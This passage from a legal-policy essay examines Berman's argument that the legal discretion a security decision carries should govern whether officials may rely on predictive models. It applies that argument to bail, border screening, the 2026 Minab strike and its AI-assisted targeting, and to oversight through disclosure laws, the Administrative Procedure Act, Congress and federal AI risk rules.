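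The general objection is that security law often gives officials the most freedom where the stakes are highest. Berman partly answers this by claiming only that discretion reflects the severity of the consequences "in most instances", and by adding that anyone who thinks the law protects people too little can argue for moving a decision along the continuum.

Other items on Berman's list of high-discretion decisions may belong elsewhere on the continuum. She says the list "arguably" includes electronic surveillance of foreigners abroad, but she also says that in high-discretion decisions the government cannot read your emails. She includes gathering one person's location data over time, but her 2017 article argued that some queries of combined records should count as searches.

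This reply saves the argument but weakens it. If a decision can be in the wrong place on the continuum, the amount of discretion is only a first guess at whether officials may rely on a prediction, and an agency still has to ask directly how serious a mistake would be and whether anyone could discover it. The guess is probably good in ordinary policing, but it is much less reliable at the border and in foreign surveillance.

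### Military targeting and the Minab strike

Berman classes military targeting as low-discretion, even though commanders have considerable freedom to choose what to attack and courts rarely review their choices. She does so because the laws of war limit targeting. Among other things, those laws forbid attacks on civilians and require commanders to do what they feasibly can to verify that a target is military.

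Berman's classification can be applied to the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026, though she has not done so herself. Maven, which analysed aerial imagery when she described it, now helps find targets. The New York Times (2026) reported that Anthropic's language model Claude worked with the Maven Smart System and other software to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets.

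On the first day of the war, missiles hit a primary school in Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that monitors civilian deaths, counts at least 157 people killed, the vast majority of them children. A preliminary US military inquiry found that American forces had carried out the strike, according to two officials cited in The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026).

Old intelligence seems to have been a large part of the problem. The school stood next to a Revolutionary Guard compound, or even within it. Satellite images show separate entrances added by early 2016 and an outdoor play area by 2017, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to check outdated intelligence.

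AI's role is less clear. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, but according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry left the role of AI unresolved in late October. Retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of an "indiscriminate attack". According to Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), the mission rejected the possibility that the school was hit accidentally during an attack on the neighbouring base. That finding does not by itself establish what the planners believed the building was.

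If the reports about old intelligence are right, opacity was probably not the main failure, because an analyst who trusted the same record could have chosen the same building. A targeting system can make such an error more dangerous by proposing targets faster than people can check them. A human who makes the final decision is a poor safeguard if he has no time to check how old the evidence is. Targeting systems can also be inaccurate. Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times put Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at roughly 60 percent, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Those figures are old, and recognizing an object is only one part of choosing a target.

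Missile strikes also lack the safeguards that Berman relies on for arrests. The people targeted get no notice or hearing, so the commander has to be satisfied with the reasons for a strike before it happens. For each target, he needs to know what evidence shows that it is military and when someone last checked that evidence. He can use a recommendation to find the relevant records, but he has to justify the attack from the records themselves.

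US Central Command has since expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The Decoder describes how an automated comparison with public maps could also flag anomalies for human review. Under the continuum, flagging anomalies is easier to accept than recommending targets, because a false alarm takes some of an analyst's time, while a false recommendation can kill people. This holds only if officers don't treat the absence of an alarm as proof that a target is lawful.

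### Predictions as leads

Berman argues that even if an agency treated a prediction as only one fact among several, a judge would not know how much weight to give an unexplained score or how much other evidence to demand. She adds that people tend to defer to computers.

*A New AI Strategy to Combat Domestic Terrorism and Violent Extremism* (Fischbach, 2020) describes a case that supports both sides. A preschool teacher in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, told the child welfare office that a three-year-old had described her mother's boyfriend bleeding and shaking on the floor. The official who took the call rated the risk low and was ready to close the file. A model then scored the family 19 on a scale from 1 to 20, and he changed his mind. A caseworker visited and found three children in immediate danger, and officials removed them from the home. The score prompted an inquiry, and the caseworker's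 findings justified the removal. But the official also abandoned his own judgment because of the score, and he might have done so even if the score had been wrong.

Berman's scheme already lets police use a prediction as a lead. They may use a model to choose whom to watch in public, because that requires no suspicion, and then seek a warrant based on what they see. The weakness in this arrangement, which her 2020 article points to, is that with enough data the government can probably find grounds to suspect almost anyone of something. If a model picks whom to watch and surveillance then supplies the grounds, every warrant may rest on real facts, but the model has still largely determined whom the police search. Leaving the model's score out of the warrant application would not prevent this, and would make it harder for a judge to notice.

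### The cost of refusing a more accurate tool

Berman accepts that people are almost certainly less accurate overall than good models. Refusing to use a model may therefore leave more innocent people in jail. Fischbach describes a study of more than a million bail cases, in which researchers estimated that judges who used predictions could jail up to 42 percent fewer people without increasing crime. Berman says that bail reforms using such tools have greatly reduced the number of people in jail before trial, yet she places bail among the decisions for which officials should not rely on predictions.

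She replies that a human decision comes with reasons that the defendant can challenge and a court can correct. The law also sacrifices accuracy for other values, as when courts exclude evidence that the police obtained illegally. Both points are fair, but she never says how many extra wrongful detentions she would accept in exchange for those reasons. A defendant whom a judge jails after a full hearing, and whom the model would have released, may not think the reasons were worth the detention.

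Using predictions only in a defendant's favor would ease the conflict. A court could release defendants whom the model rates as low-risk and give everyone else a full hearing without the score. Nobody would then go to jail because of an unexplained score, but the public would be at risk if the court released someone dangerous whom the model had rated as low-risk. Judges would also have to avoid treating the hearing itself as a sign that the defendant is dangerous.

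The argument from accuracy is weaker in intelligence work. Fischbach points out that models for bail and child welfare learn from detailed personal histories, including what happened after officials intervened. Intelligence agencies usually collect fragments of information and have no uniform standards for recording how their interventions turned out. To argue that a model would spare innocent people, an agency needs to count the model's false positives, which it often can't do at the border.

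## Oversight by Congress, agencies and courts

People outside an agency can't object to a predictive model if they don't know the agency has one. Berman finds that federal disclosure laws reveal the least about security and law enforcement, where a false positive can do the most harm to a person.

The Federal Agency Data Mining Reporting Act of 2007 requires agencies to report to Congress every year on their data mining programmes, including the programmes' goals and the data they use. But classified and "law enforcement sensitive" details go into an annex that the public cannot see. The members of Congress who oversee the agencies can read it, but they can't openly discuss it with independent experts or with the people the programmes affect. The Act also covers only searches for patterns. A search for a named person doesn't count as data mining under the Act, however much the search reveals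 about her.

The Privacy Act of 1974 also requires an agency to publish a notice when it creates or changes a set of records that it searches by name or another identifier. The E-Government Act of 2002 requires privacy impact assessments, in which agencies explain what personal information they collect, why they need it, and how they will use and protect it. Berman objects that such laws often exempt law enforcement or let agencies keep law enforcement's use of these tools from the public. The documents agencies do publish tend to be vague. Critics she cites add that people cannot usefully comment on a system's design when its specifications and source code are hidden.

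The department's data mining report for 2016, for example, vaguely describes Customs and Border Protection's rules for finding risky cargo as "driven by algorithms to identify obvious and non-obvious relationships among data inputs". The public can learn from this that a computer looks for patterns, but not which mistakes it makes or how often. Even less is public about the National Security Analysis Center, a part of the Justice Department with access to more than 130 databases holding some two billion records. Berman is sure it uses machine learning, but says one can only speculate about the purpose and results.

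Berman doesn't expect agencies to publish everything. She says it isn't feasible for the government to reveal which features its border models use. An agency that could measure a model's error rates could still publish them without telling smugglers what to avoid.

### Officials and vendors as policymakers

Berman argues that when security officials and the companies that supply them build policy choices into a model, they are settling questions that need democratic debate.

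Berman gives the example of the "Extreme Vetting Initiative" of President Trump's first term. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) wanted software to estimate an applicant's probability of becoming a "positively contributing member of society". Technology experts objected that no computational method could assess this reliably or objectively. A programmer would have had to substitute something measurable, perhaps earnings, and would in effect have decided what makes a good immigrant. Immigration and Customs Enforcement dropped the plan for predictive software in 2018 after public criticism. The critics could object because they learned of the plan before anyone built the model, which is rare in security work.

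Less ambitious projects also require translating law into code. Laws are often vague on purpose, while code has to be exact, and few people understand both. Berman quotes a programmer saying of his profession that "it's not our job to figure out if it's right or not". She also cites the legal scholar Danielle Citron's account of Colorado's public benefits system, whose programmers wrote errors into the rules.

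Agencies may also depend on vendors for evidence that a product works. According to Berman's sources, all the research on PredPol's crime forecasts came from people with a financial stake in the company. A 2013 review found that risk assessment tools usually had only one or two validation studies, often conducted by the tools' developers. An agency that relies on such studies lets the seller both choose the policy and judge whether it succeeds.

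Berman doesn't propose a procedure for debating these choices, but she cites Jeremy Waldron's view that law consists partly of arguing about what its rules mean and how to apply them. If programmers settle such arguments when they design a model, the public would have to take part at that stage.

### The Administrative Procedure Act

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a federal agency must usually publish a proposal and consider the public's comments before making a binding rule. Citron argues that computer systems turn individual decisions into rulemaking, because the code applies the same policy to every case.

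A dispute about body scanners suggests how the duty to invite public comments could apply to AI models. In 2011 a federal appeals court in Washington held that the Transportation Security Administration should have invited comments before making the scanners its main method of screening air passengers. The court let the agency keep using them while it sought comments, and the agency did not issue a final rule until 2016. A model that selects passengers for extra screening could affect them just as much. However, an agency might reply that the model only guides its officers and does not bind anyone. The Administrative Procedure Act also exempts military and foreign affairs functions from the duty to invite comments.

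The Act's other main safeguard is judicial review. Courts must set aside agency action that is "arbitrary and capricious". In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court explained that an agency must examine the relevant data and show a rational connection between the facts and its decision. Judges assess the reasons the agency gave when it acted, and its lawyers can't substitute better ones later.

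Berman mentions this standard only briefly, as one of the limits that can make a decision low-discretion, but it helps explain her objection to opacity. Suppose an agency cancels a woman's membership of a trusted-traveller scheme because a model gave her a high risk score. The agency can produce the score and its input data, but it can't say which facts mattered, so a judge can't tell whether those facts were rationally connected to the cancellation. If officials then search her file for a respectable reason, they may give the judge one that had nothing to do with the decision.

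Cary Coglianese, an administrative law scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, is much less worried. In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), he and David Lehr argued that agencies could use machine learning within existing legal limits. In *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (2019), they added that an agency could give adequate reasons by explaining what it designed a model to do, how the model works in general, and how it tested the model. They expected courts to defer to agencies on technical questions. On this view, the agency could defend the cancellation by showing that its model was a sound way to identify risky travellers, even if nobody could trace how the model produced the individual score.

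Berman wants reasons specific to the individual traveller, and evidence that the model usually works would not satisfy her. Coglianese may better predict what courts would accept, particularly when little is at stake for the individual. But his approach depends on good testing, and an agency can't fully test its model if it never learns whether the people it turned away were dangerous. It could therefore have trouble meeting his standard as well as hers.

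The Act also leaves out many security decisions. Courts cannot use it to review action that is "committed to agency discretion by law". In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court applied this exception to the CIA director's decision to dismiss an employee, though it let the man pursue constitutional claims. The Act does not apply to local police departments either. Its protection is therefore weakest for many of the decisions where Berman would allow predictions. This gap does little harm when a mistake delays someone by a few minutes, but it is serious when a discretionary decision has grave consequences.

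### Searching data the government already holds

Berman's 2017 article on database queries proposes a larger role for courts. Courts have generally read the Fourth Amendment to limit how the government collects information, but not what it does with information it has lawfully collected. Berman thinks this reading overlooks what the legal scholar Daniel Solove calls the aggregation problem. A person's purchases, trips and phone records may each reveal little, but together they could show that she is seriously ill or has changed her religion.

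Berman would treat a query about a particular US person as a search if it returns knowledge that the government could have collected directly only through a search. Officials would then need approval beforehand, sufficient cause, and a specific description of what they were looking for. This rule would be hard to apply because officials can't know what a query will return until they run it. An earlier abstract of the article used a more workable test, based on whether the query was reasonably likely to expose knowledge that officials could get only by combining records. Berman wants constitutional limits of this kind because she does not think statutes or regulations would be enough.

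Berman's model is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which supervises some national security surveillance. The court had sometimes restricted queries for reasons resembling Fourth Amendment concerns, without explicitly basing the restrictions on the Constitution. The title of her earlier article, *Quasi-Constitutional Protections and Government Surveillance* (2016), describes such limits well. One required National Security Agency analysts to have a reasonable suspicion about a phone number before searching the agency's bulk phone records for that number's contacts.

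But the same court has refused to go as far as Berman wants. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad, including those with Americans. According to the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that wants agencies to get warrants, the court has held for years that searching this data for information about an American is not a separate Fourth Amendment event. Cato also objected that a June 2026 Senate bill contained no warrant requirement. Other judges have come closer to Berman's position. In *United States v. Hasbajrami* (2019), a federal appeals court in New York held that such searches must be reasonable in their own right, and a trial judge later found that warrantless searches of the data in that case had violated the Fourth Amendment.

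Applying the proposal to machine learning is an inference, and the proposal doesn't fit perfectly. A predictive model can examine everyone's records without an analyst naming anyone, so a rule about queries on particular people might not cover it. But when the model scores a named American, the privacy problem is the same, because the agency has combined scattered records to learn something about her. A court could apply Berman's reasoning at that point.

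Prior approval would help only if agencies obeyed its conditions. Berman's own 2023 article lists many surveillance violations, which is a reason to doubt that agencies would comply without other changes.

### How Congress gets information

Congress can demand more information than the annual data mining reports contain, but the executive may refuse. Berman (2021), in *Weaponizing the Office of Legal Counsel*, attributes part of the executive's advantage in such disputes to the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The office's legal opinions bind the executive branch unless the President or the Attorney General overrides them. Berman argues that its opinions on the separation of powers favour the President and make it easier for him to resist Congress.

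Disputes over information seldom reach a court. The two sides usually negotiate, and the result depends heavily on public opinion. An existing legal opinion makes it easier for officials to refuse, because they can present the refusal as obedience to settled law. It can also discourage a President who would prefer to compromise. In a 1982 memorandum, the office warned that giving way once tends to produce more frequent and vigorous demands. Delay also usually helps the executive, because it already has the documents.

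Berman suggests that the office include the best opposing arguments in its opinions, much as intelligence agencies use "red teams" to challenge their own conclusions. The change would be modest, and the President could still follow the office's advice. She also considers making the office more independent, but acknowledges that a President might then trust it less and ignore it.

Berman's model for a fully independent office is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, whose five members serve staggered six-year terms and cannot all come from one party. The board cannot bind the executive, but its reports on surveillance have been influential. By 2016 the government had implemented all 22 of its recommendations at least in part. The board has been a less encouraging example since January 2025, when President Trump removed its three Democratic members and left it without a quorum.

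Berman proposes that Congress create its own legal office, perhaps inside the Congressional Research Service. Each chamber could adopt a rule that the office's opinions on the separation of powers represent its official position unless members vote otherwise. A cheaper option is an archive of the legal arguments Congress has made in the past. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, found that the Trump administration had broken the law by withholding military aid from Ukraine. Berman points out that this finding gave Congress a strong legal argument and influenced public debate. But she doubts that members want to commit to consistent positions, and the House rejected a similar Senate plan in 1978.

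Berman gives the courts a smaller role. Judges dislike these disputes, individual members of Congress can seldom sue, and a ruling about one witness may not settle the next case. John Bolton, a former national security adviser, argued during the first Trump impeachment that a ruling about the former White House counsel would not bind him, because that case did not involve national security information.

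These proposals concern Congress and the presidency in general rather than AI. They could matter, though, to a committee that wanted a targeting model's test results or the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry into the Minab strike. A stronger legal office might help the committee obtain these documents, but the committee would also need technical staff who could understand them.

### Deeks and the "double black box"

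Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, deals more directly with secrecy around military AI. In *Predicting Enemies* (2018), she uses the term "double black box" to describe how opaque algorithms make it even harder for outsiders to judge the legality of military operations, which is already difficult. She urges the military to explain how and why it uses predictive algorithms, and on what legal basis. She expects this to improve its decisions and win public support. Her 2025 book, *The Double Black Box*, applies the concept to national security AI more broadly.

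Deeks and Berman agree about much of the problem, but Deeks is more willing to accept predictions in detention and targeting. The published policy Deeks proposes would not meet Berman's objection, because it would not explain why the military chose a particular building or person. Deeks's proposal is more useful for overseeing a military that will use these tools anyway, because it would give Congress and the public a standard for judging a strike even when nobody could bring the case before a court.

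### Rules that sort AI by risk

In April 2025 the White House budget office issued rules for federal agencies' use of AI. The rules classify a use as "high-impact" if the output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. Agencies must test and monitor such systems, assess their impact, and provide human oversight. The border agency's social media tool is classified as high-impact. The rules do not apply to national security systems, which include those used for intelligence and military command.

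President Biden had addressed those systems in a national security memorandum of October 2024. The framework issued with it banned some uses, including letting AI make the final decision on whether a person may enter the United States. It allowed others, such as classifying someone as a suspected terrorist, under stricter controls. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a review of Biden's AI policies, so the framework is a better guide to how officials have tried to sort AI uses than to the rules that bind agencies now.

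Both documents sort uses of AI by their possible consequences, whereas Berman would sort them by how much discretion the law gives the official. The two approaches often agree, because she treats discretion as a guide to harm. They can differ when an officer refuses a foreigner entry. Berman's continuum, read literally, favours using a prediction there, but the Biden framework would bar the model from making the final decision. An officer could easily have satisfied that ban on paper, though, by approving whatever the model recommended.

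Berman's approach to arrests is stricter than the budget office's. Under the office's rules, an agency could use a prediction to help justify an otherwise lawful arrest if it had tested the model and a person supervised the model's use. Berman would still want facts about the individual suspect.
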